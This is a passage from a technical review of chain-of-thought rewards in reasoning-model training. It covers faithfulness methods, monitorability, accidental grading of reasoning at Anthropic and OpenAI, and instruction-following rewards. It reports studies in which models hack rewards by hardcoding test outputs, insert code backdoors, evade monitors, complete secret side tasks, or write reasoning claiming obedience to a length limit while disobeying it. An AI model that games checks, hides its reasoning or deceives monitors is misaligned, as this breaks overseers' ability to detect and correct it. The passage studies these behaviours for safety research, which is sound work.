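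The gate changes the incentive because a correct answer that contradicts its reasoning no longer earns a reward. But a model can satisfy the gate either by writing reasoning to fit an answer it has already chosen or by letting the reasoning determine the answer, even when the reasoning is wrong. Outputs A and B from the worked example are both consistent, so they would still receive the same reward.

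### Changing the update instead of the reward

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward unchanged and alters the step in which training adjusts the model. Information can reach the answer directly from the prompt or by way of the chain of thought. Besides sufficiency and necessity, the paper defines completeness, which holds if the prompt P says almost nothing more about the answer A once the chain of thought C is known:

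$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

If a hint changes the answer but leaves no trace in the reasoning, completeness fails.

The paper tests four ways of discouraging the direct route:

- **Update mask.** While computing the update, training prevents the answer tokens from drawing on the prompt, so it can improve the answer only through the chain of thought.
- **Gradient mask.** The model computes as usual, but training does not strengthen the direct connections from prompt to answer.
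- **CoT Gradient.** Only the chain-of-thought positions contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- **FACT.** Training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to do the most harm, so relying on it becomes less useful.

None of these completely blocks the direct route from prompt to answer, because a model's internal representations at the chain-of-thought positions can carry information from the prompt that the words there do not express.

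One experiment trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made the guess appear in the reasoning substantially more often. The researchers then changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain of thought and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, the prompt had more influence. After training with either mask or CoT Gradient, the chain of thought had at least about as much influence as the prompt.

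This is better evidence of causation than a higher rate of mentions, because it comes from changing the text. But a model can use its chain of thought without doing the arithmetic, by copying the professor's guess into its reasoning and then taking its answer from there. CoT Gradient did improve accuracy on problems with wrong guesses, so it seems to have reduced the use of this shortcut as well as exposing it.

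In a programming experiment, models kept using the shortcut. The reward depended on tests visible in the prompt, which models could pass by listing the expected outputs instead of repairing the code. The pass rate on visible tests rose to nearly 100%, but on hidden tests it levelled off at about 32%. The reasoning almost never revealed the shortcut after ordinary GRPO or training with the gradient mask, but it did so much more often after the other three methods. In a published example, the prompt told the model not to list the test inputs in this way, and the models from all four training methods shown did it anyway. Three of them first wrote out the forbidden table in their reasoning, which made the disobedience visible.

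A third experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without any hints and then added wrong hints at test time. Models trained with ordinary GRPO and with CoT Gradient followed these hints about equally often. During ordinary GRPO training, the model became less likely to mention a hint it had followed. With CoT Gradient, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 90% of the time.

These methods leave the reward unchanged, so the same policies maximise it. A model that answers without relying on its written reasoning can still earn the full reward. The methods influence which of the equally rewarded policies training finds, much as the starting model does under ordinary GRPO.

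Some of the supporting measurements are less well validated. The paper's main measures compare how sensitive the answer is to prompt tokens and to chain-of-thought tokens. The researchers tested these measures on two models, one that admitted using hints 89.4% of the time and one that did so 54.3% of the time. The measures ranked the models in the expected order, but with only two models, a random ranking would do so half the time. Another proposed measure of necessity ranked them in the reverse order.

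### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

Improving a model's result on one test of faithfulness does not always improve its results on others. Sivakumaran and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B directly to admit its use of hints. The share of cases in which it did so rose from 65.9% to 78.4%, a far larger increase than with REMUL. But the early-answering score fell from 0.429 to 0.389 and the added-mistakes score from 0.697 to 0.672, which means the model relied less on the rest of its reasoning. Accuracy also fell by almost 5 points.

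Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. For contextual measures, researchers change the text and check how the answer changes. For parametric measures, they change the model itself by making it unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. If a model adding 1 to 100 forgot how to pair the numbers but still answered 5050, that step would not count as faithful.

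They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure, and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. In other runs, they trained it only to imitate the best. Because the scores come from interventions on the model, they can distinguish a model that uses its written reasoning from one that doesn't, unlike scores based on the text alone. The scores are slow to compute, which ruled out GRPO. The experiments covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

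| Trained on | Measured on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A contextual measure | Another contextual measure | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| A contextual measure | The parametric measure | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| The parametric measure | A contextual measure | 47 of 55 (85%) |

The first row covers four contextual measures that corrupt the chain of thought. The last row also includes a measure that compares the parts of the prompt that influence the reasoning with those that influence the answer.

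Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric training is the more reliable way to improve faithfulness in general. The counts support this for contextual measures, which improved more often after parametric training than after training on a different contextual measure. But the two directions of transfer had similar rates of improvement, 83% and 85%. The 85% figure leaves out one model's imitation run on one dataset, and would have been 78% if none of that run's five comparisons had improved.

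Two contextual measures seem to conflict. One adds a mistake to the reasoning and gives a higher score if the model becomes less confident in its original answer. The other rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning, and the ideal result is no change. For example, a model that follows the pairing argument should change its answer if "fifty pairs" becomes "fifty-one pairs", but not if it becomes "50 couples". Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 comparisons. Making a model more sensitive to its written reasoning may also make it more sensitive to harmless rewording.

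Combining the weights of separately trained models improved some measures but did not resolve this conflict. For Llama3.1-8B, one such combination raised the early-answering score from 0.121 to 0.376 and the added-mistakes score from 0.097 to 0.226, but it moved the paraphrasing score further from the ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

With faithfulness training, accuracy rose in every run on one dataset and barely changed on average on the other. Accuracy fell when Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded agreement alone, so whether faithfulness conflicts with correctness may depend on the measure and the training method. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists for a model's actual internal reasoning. An improvement is more credible when the measures agree, but they could all miss the same kind of unfaithful reasoning.

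## Does scoring the chain of thought make it less informative?

Step rewards and most faithfulness rewards need a checker that reads the chain of thought. But developers also use that text to see what a model is doing, often with a second model, called a monitor, that searches it for signs of misbehaviour. Once the text affects the reward, training favours text that scores well, which may not be the text that best describes the model's reasoning. The best-known finding is that penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought can remove them from the text without stopping the behaviour. A reward for sound steps might likewise improve the text without improving the reasoning, which would make the remaining flaws harder to find.

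Most research on this problem measures monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can reveal that a program will cheat its tests without describing everything that led the model to write it.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

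Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the damage before training in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026). They split the total reward into two parts:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{output}}(x,o) + R_{\mathrm{CoT}}(x,c)$$

where c is the chain of thought and o is the final output. The output reward acts on the model's computation, because the model must do whatever work a good output requires. The chain-of-thought reward acts only on the wording. What happens to monitorability depends on whether the same text can satisfy both:

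- The rewards are aligned if writing a high-scoring chain of thought makes the model do work that also improves its output. Monitorability should rise.
- They are orthogonal if some high-scoring text also describes the necessary work accurately. Monitorability should stay the same. For example, a model that earns a reward for reasoning in capital letters can still write out a plan to cheat.
- They are in conflict if no high-scoring text can describe the work that a good output requires. Monitorability should fall.

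In one experiment, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips and report its final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about coins. For example, if the coin starts heads up and is turned over, left alone, and then turned over twice more, its successive states are tails, tails, heads and tails. A model that cannot work out the result in one step has to record each state, so the output reward encourages it to keep the record, while a length penalty encourages it to shorten the record, perhaps to "T T H T". The model can still use these letters, but a monitor cannot tell that they refer to a coin. In the actual experiment, the length penalty produced abbreviations that left the subject of the reasoning ambiguous, and monitorability fell.

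The abbreviated text may still determine the answer. If an experimenter changed the last letter to H, the model might well answer "heads". It would then pass a faithfulness test based on such edits, even though a monitor could no longer follow its reasoning.

Kaufmann and colleagues also used a task in which models put backdoors into code and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoors. They tested several pairs of rewards on both tasks, using ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model adapts to feedback in its prompt. Monitorability collapsed under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others. These results support the prediction that in-conflict rewards lower monitorability. They give weaker support to the prediction that aligned rewards raise it, because staying high is not the same as rising.

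In-conflict rewards were also much harder for models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong initial tendency to reason openly, which could explain why some earlier experiments put pressure on the chain of thought without making it misleading.

### Classifying step, format and length rewards

The table applies the framework to the rewards in question. The last column gives conditions under which the usual classification would probably be wrong.

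| Reward for the chain of thought | Usual class | When it could be in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | Aligned | The model can get the answer only by recall or a shortcut |
| Set tags or a required language | Orthogonal | The model cannot do the necessary reasoning in that form |
| Short length | Orthogonal if the limit is loose | The limit leaves no room for the steps the answer needs |

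Kaufmann and colleagues give step supervision as an example of an aligned reward, because a model that has to write a sound derivation is likely to reach a better answer. This is convincing if the model can carry out the derivation. But a model that can only recall that the numbers from 1 to 100 sum to 5050 has to write a pairing argument it didn't use to get the answer, just to satisfy a step checker. Whether step supervision is aligned therefore depends on the model's abilities, and could differ between two problems in the same training set.

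Whether scoring makes the chain of thought less informative also depends on what the checker rewards. For example, the PRM mentioned earlier rewarded near-empty text that could not describe any calculation. The faithfulness rewards in the previous section are meant to be aligned, but they too may reward something unintended.

The framework applies poorly to recalled answers. It assumes that the model does its important reasoning in the chain of thought, and that the chain of thought is transparent at the start of training. A model that recalls a total and then justifies it violates both assumptions.

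With length rewards, the problem is a matter of degree. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on science questions with a length penalty gated on correctness. A judge rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the output) and for legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two, so a chain of thought with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 3 scores about 3.46.

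| Test questions | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell steadily but did not collapse. A length penalty can evidently conflict with some of the reasoning while leaving most of it readable. A division into three classes does not capture this. The gate did not prevent the decline, because a correct answer can follow from text that leaves out steps.

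The KL penalty is another uncertain case, because it applies to the chain of thought as well as the output. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment after being told not to. The chain of thought was unfaithful in the run with a KL penalty and faithful in the run without one. If the starting model rarely writes about cheating, the penalty may act as an in-conflict reward. With only two runs, though, the difference could be due to chance.

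### A reward that makes the text more informative

Scoring the chain of thought can also have the opposite effect. Anwar and colleagues reward a chain of thought $c_i$ for making its own output $o_i$ more probable than the other chains of thought in the group do:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

Here n is the number of solutions in the group and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose an output has probability 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, divided by the output's length. If the output is equally probable after all four, the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative texts. A separate constraint limits how much the model can change its output after a given chain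 of thought.

This training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond in the model with shortened reasoning, and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. On AIME it recovered 23.6%. Anwar and colleagues also tested it on a coding model that they had trained to evade a monitor.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that honestly pass | 11.2% | 48.6% |
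| Cheating solutions that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other solutions that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less often. Without the constraint on outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but also flagged 20.1% of the other solutions.

This reward would not distinguish the valid solution V from the spurious S1 and S2. If the output is just 5050 and is equally probable after each solution, all three earn zero. A model that recalls the total also earns zero. The reward makes the text a better guide to what the model will output, which is useful to a monitor, but it does not require valid reasoning.

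### Can the text mislead when no one scores it?

If scoring the chain of thought makes it less informative, rewarding only the output should avoid the problem. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this with three tasks in which the reward contradicted the purpose of the prompt. They also trained control models with rewards that matched that purpose.

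| Task | What the prompt calls for | What the misspecified reward pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | A fair comparison of two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini |
| Coding | A correct program | Passing some of the tests but not all |

Three open-weight models, two from OpenAI and one from Nvidia, learned the unwanted behaviour that was rewarded in training. On average, 87% of their outputs showed it, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the output, flagged only 18% of these cases. Replacing a weaker monitor with this one helped a little on writing and coding but not on judging, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

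In the writing task, models sometimes disobeyed the length limit while their reasoning suggested they were obeying it. Their outputs could be three times the limit, even though the reasoning mainly discussed how to stay within it. Removing the limit from the prompt did not solve the problem, because the monitor did worse with two of the models. It did better with the third, whose reasoning listed many topics and so indicated that the response would be long.

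The paper's title overstates one point, because the low monitorability scores do not by themselves show that the text had become less informative. There was almost no misbehaviour to detect before training, and Yan and Hewitt describe monitorability as remaining low while misbehaviour increased. In some coding runs, however, the text clearly deteriorated, shrinking to phrases such as "Output code".

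These results expose a gap in the framework of Kaufmann and colleagues. With no reward on the chain of thought, the output reward has nothing to conflict with, but the text can still be misleading. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mostly reason about their prompt, and can keep doing so while learning to maximise a reward that the prompt does not mention.

### Training the model to state what the reward pays for

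Their remedy, reward description training, still rewards only the output. It uses two training runs. During the first, Yan and Hewitt save the model's attempts at 50 prompts every ten steps, along with the rewards. Another language model reads attempts at the five prompts where rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what earns a high reward. The researchers add each description to the prompt of the original, untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward the most.

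The second run starts from the original model. For each prompt, half of the solutions come from a version of the prompt that includes the description, but the update treats every solution as a response to the plain prompt. If solutions that discuss the reward earn more, the model learns to discuss it without seeing the description. When all the solutions in a group came from the version with the description, nearly all of them mentioned the reward, so there were too few solutions without a mention for the update to favour mentioning it.

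The table gives averages over the three models and three tasks. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and combine the detection rate with the avoidance of false alarms.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Reward description training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the unwanted behaviour | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Detection rate | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Score for detecting the behaviour | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Score for detecting the misspecified reward | 0.17 | 0.59 |

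Detection improved far more than either score because false alarms increased. Some false alarms arise only because the coding task does not count a program that fails every test as misbehaviour, even if the model meant to write a faulty one. Others are real mistakes by the monitor. In the judging task, the description of the correct reward told the control models to aim for a tie regardless of quality, so the monitor flagged models that were behaving as intended.

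Neither score rose for one combination, gpt-oss-120b on the writing task. The model exceeded the limit in 45% of outputs after the new training, down from 100% before.

Reward description training makes misbehaviour visible but does not remove most of it. The description from the first run may be at least as useful as the second run. According to one description, for example, exceeding a limit of 1,351 words predicted a high reward. A developer who read that could correct the reward.

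### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

The experiments so far are small compared with the training of commercial models, for which evidence comes mainly from accidents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

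Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Paraphrasing that reasoning did not hinder the model's performance on mathematics problems, so it apparently did not rely on hidden meanings in the wording for those problems. But in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long chains of thought, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the error influenced such abilities. The comparison cannot show whether it did, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which had the same error.

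The safety organisation Redwood Research criticised the company's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error had already exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. The chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

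In May 2026, OpenAI reported that grader models had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely, because access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

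Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases, the penalty would apply to about 15 trajectories in a million overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might then stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed such statements.

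### How much harm has grading done?

Weak or accidental pressure on the chain of thought may do little to make it less informative. OpenAI's broader study of monitorability found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. OpenAI also deliberately graded the chain of thought in a set of experiments. All but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change substantially. This fits the finding by Kaufmann and colleagues that in-conflict rewards are hard to learn.

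The limits of those measurements leave room for a more worrying interpretation. An average can hide the loss of rare statements, and different properties of the text may change at different speeds during training. Redwood also points out that even a small fraction of a commercial training run could involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject, so small experiments might understate the effect.

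Both readings allow for other causes. Redwood suspects that the accidents matter less than two other kinds of training. One is ordinary training on outputs, which can change how a model writes its chain of thought. The other is training on text from earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview was trained partly on transcripts of earlier models, and that this line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

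OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may also show less of its reasoning, though grading is not necessarily the cause. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe the model does more of its reasoning outside the text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected to what he called confused reporting on the subject.

Given the available evidence, the known cases of accidentally scoring the chain of thought are unlikely to have made it much less informative in general, though a narrow loss is still possible. We can infer little from this evidence about deliberately rewarding reasoning steps throughout training, which would put much stronger pressure on the chain of thought.

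### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

The laboratories have responded by trying to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommended that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Outside checks are only beginning. Under an agreement that Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert oversight, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

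Applied strictly, the practice rules out most of the remedies for spurious reasoning discussed so far, including PRMs, step-wise rubrics and consistency gates. V, S1 and S2 then earn the same reward again whenever the final output contains only the number.

A developer could instead ask for a derivation in the final output and grade that. This would penalise S1 if its false premise appeared there, without putting direct pressure on the chain of thought. But training on outputs can still affect the chain of thought, and the model could give the grader a derivation that differs from how it reasoned. The developer could check the ungraded chain of thought for such mismatches, as long as the results never became part of the reward.

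## Do format and compliance rewards make reasoning models follow instructions?

In experiments, compliance rewards have made models better at obeying the kinds of constraint the rewards check, usually with little loss of accuracy in mathematics. The gains on new kinds of constraint are mostly smaller. Except in the work on length, these experiments tend to reward obedience and correct answers on separate prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can solve a hard problem while obeying an instruction.

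### DeepSeek's format and language rewards

The format reward in *DeepSeek-R1* requires the same tags around every chain of thought, so a model can earn it while ignoring the user's instructions. The language reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, and DeepSeek-AI adds it directly to the rest of the reward. If a tenth of the words are in another language, the reward falls by 0.1. Mixing languages to that extent therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

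DeepSeek-AI tested this term by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the term, but its language consistency held steady with it. The term left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek-AI kept the term despite the lower coding scores because people find the text easier to read. It warns that R1 may still reason and reply in English when a query is in a language other than English or Chinese.

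Scores from each stage of R1's development suggest that these two rewards did little for instruction following in general.

| Model | Latest stage of training | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with answer and format rewards | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| R1-Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand example solutions | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with the language reward | 72.0 | 74.0 |
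| R1-Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 varied examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 83.3 | 79.8 |

The stage that introduced the language reward raised the IFEval score by only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement came during imitation training, and DeepSeek-AI credits the instruction-following data in the last two stages. The final stage also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

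### Rewarding a requested length

A length request varies from prompt to prompt, so a model has to read it to obey it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, each followed by an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens. If n* is the requested length and n the actual length, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[a(y)=a^*] - 0.0003\,|n^*-n|$$

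Missing the target length by 500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.15. A correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one of exactly the right length, unless it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. Misses that large are possible because the requested lengths ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens. If the user asks for 100 tokens, a correct solution of 3,500 tokens gets a reward of −0.02, and a wrong one of 100 tokens gets 0.

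After 700 training steps, the average length on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the target. This average hides larger errors on individual problems, because solutions that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, in which they do not cancel, was 18%, or about 370 tokens for a target of 2,000. Further training reduced it to 10%. The model controlled length less accurately on subjects outside its training data. The average length was off by 21% on science and law-school admission questions and by 41% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest errors on MMLU came when targets were high and the questions gave the model little to reason about.

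Accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length requests, and most of the difference came from AIME problems. Both models had trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, so the comparison leaves out the accuracy lost to that limit. Requests for shorter reasoning also lowered accuracy, which rose roughly with the logarithm of the length. But the model seems to have learned from the reward to fit its reasoning to the space available, since at 512 and 1,024 tokens it was 20 to 25 points more accurate than a method that simply cuts the reasoning off at the limit.

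The exact-length reward also encourages padding, because a model that could finish in 300 tokens loses reward if the user asked for 2,000. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version for maximum lengths:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[a(y)=a^*]\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

This reward is gated, since a wrong answer earns nothing whatever its length. The limit is soft. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.65 at 500 tokens below it and 0.35 at 500 above. This version matched the accuracy of the model trained without length requests, often with far fewer tokens than the exact-length version.

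Developers of larger models have adopted the method. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), training used the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and the maximum-length reward for about 100, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Rewards that favour shorter text without a requested length can be less stable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that under GRPO they tend to cause an early collapse, in which accuracy drops abruptly as solutions shrink. One remedy, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty only to prompts that the model already answers correctly often enough. Random target lengths probably avoid much of this danger, because they do not push every solution to be shorter.

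### Constraints that need a judge

Many instructions combine constraints that a program can check, such as keywords and word counts, with others that require judgement, such as tone. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces RAIF, a training method that checks the first kind with a program and has a language model give a yes-or-no verdict on the second. An answer earns 2 if it meets every constraint, −2 if it meets none and partial credit in between. The model also gains 1 if it uses the right tags and loses 1 if it doesn't.

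The researchers wanted to correct what they call superficial reasoning, in which a model paraphrases the instruction without working out what it requires. For example, if an instruction asks for a poem when the input mentions the sea and a summary otherwise, a model that only repeats the instruction hasn't determined which to write. Asking Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason first lowered its average score on seven benchmarks from 50.6 to 38.8, a larger effect than most of those Li and colleagues found.

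RAIF has two remedies. The first filters prompts. For each prompt, the model also writes answers with an empty chain of thought, and the prompt counts towards the update only if the best answer with reasoning scores at least as high as the worst answer without it. The second trains the model to imitate expert responses, with reasoning taken from DeepSeek-R1.

The filter does not guarantee that every chain of thought it keeps causes better compliance, although the researchers claim it does. A prompt can pass even when reasoning makes the answers much worse. For example, it passes if three answers with reasoning score −2 and the fourth scores 0.5, while the answers without reasoning score 0.5, 2, 2 and 2.

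Tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separate the effects of the data and the two remedies. Except in the first row, the model reasoned before answering.

| Training | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 72.58 |
| None, reasoning first | 68.28 |
| Mathematics only | 72.12 |
| Instructions only, both remedies | 64.81 |
| Mathematics and instructions, no remedy | 67.87 |
| Mathematics and instructions, filter only | 71.15 |
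| Mathematics and instructions, imitation only | 72.05 |
| Mathematics and instructions, both remedies | 73.44 |

Training on mathematics alone recovered most of the score the model lost by reasoning before answering. Adding instructions and their compliance reward without either remedy lowered the score again, and the full method scored less than a point above the untrained model's direct answers. For this model, the compliance reward on its own seems to have contributed little. The benefit of mathematics training is surprising because Fu and colleagues found that such training slightly lowered compliance on MathIF. However, the starting points differ, since the untrained model here did worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly.

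Smaller models gained more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score rose by 11.7 points, although supervised fine-tuning alone raised it by 9.1. Among reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 10.5 points and the 7-billion-parameter version only 0.6. Although the larger model's average barely changed, its IFEval score rose from 60.8 to 71.4 and its score on ComplexBench, where constraints can depend on one another, fell from 66.9 to 62.0.

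### A checker without a stronger teacher

RAIF depends on a stronger model for its expert responses. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a classifier on the model's own outputs. The method adds constraints to an instruction one at a time and collects a response at each stage. For each constraint, the response collected just after it was added is used as an example of obeying it, and the response collected just before as an example of disobeying it. The classifier learns to tell the two apart, and its estimated probability that a response obeys the constraint becomes the reward for constraints such as style. Programs check the other constraints, and the total reward is the average over all of them.

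The labels can be wrong. For example, a model that already writes formally will give a formal response without being asked for one. Human annotators still agreed closely with the labels, but the checker trained on them was less accurate than the labels themselves. On 50 hand-labelled groups of responses, its rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.61 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings), compared with 0.73 for the much larger QwQ-32B. However, the checker took 0.3 seconds per group and QwQ-32B took 35.7, which matters when training has to score many thousands of responses.

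Ren and colleagues tested the method on reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval. Unlike with RAIF, it also rose on ComplexBench, from 55.2 to 60.7. To preserve the model's other abilities, they included about 6,400 mathematics and science questions with an outcome reward in training. Its average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0. The two AIME scores fell, from 51.2 to 49.9 and from 38.7 to 36.0, while a logic benchmark improved. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so falls of this size could be due to chance.

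When Ren and colleagues removed the programs and used the learned checker for every constraint, the IFEval score still rose, to 67.5. On Collie, a benchmark whose constraints differ from those in training, the score fell from 25.2 before training to 20.1. Training with both kinds of checker raised it to 27.0. Ren and colleagues conclude that the programs are needed to prevent reward hacking. The result fits that explanation, but the learned checker may also just be bad at judging precise rules.

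### Learning from partly obedient responses

When an instruction has five or more constraints, a model may never meet them all, and a reward for full compliance then gives it nothing to learn from. Averaging the reward over constraints helps, but it can give different failures the same reward. If the user wants a reply in French and under 50 words, a short English reply and a long French one both score 0.5.

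*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), which takes a failed response and rewrites the instruction to remove the constraints that the response broke. The short English reply, for example, gets a reward of 0 under the original instruction and 1 under a version that asks only for fewer than 50 words. Training pairs the reply with both versions, so the model learns which instruction the reply fits. For each prompt, the model writes six responses, and HiR replays two of the failures. It selects them by how uncertain the model was while writing them and how many constraints they met, giving more weight to the number of constraints met as training proceeds.

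The table compares HiR with ordinary reinforcement learning on the share of constraints met. IFBench, a benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues, contains 58 constraints chosen to differ from those in earlier benchmarks.

| Model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 71.2 | 23.8 |
| | Share of constraints met | 79.1 | 26.6 |
| | HiR | 83.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 72.6 | 26.2 |
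| | Share of constraints met | 77.3 | 31.6 |
| | HiR | 81.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | None | 83.4 | 29.9 |
| | Share of constraints met | 85.8 | 36.9 |
| | HiR | 86.3 | 40.5 |

When the researchers replayed failures at random instead of selecting them, HiR kept roughly half of its advantage over the simpler reward on IFBench, so both the replay and the selection seem to matter. Scores on three mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks changed by at most 2.8 points. All three models are instruction-tuned models without a long chain of thought, so HiR may not work equally well for reasoning models.

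### Do the gains extend to unfamiliar constraints?

A model could learn the constraints in its training set without getting better at following instructions in general. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* reports that this happened to Tülu 3, which was rewarded for meeting IFEval-style constraints during training but got worse on IFBench. RAIF avoided a decline, but it raised IFBench scores by only 1.3 to 2.5 points for the Qwen-based models, including those distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

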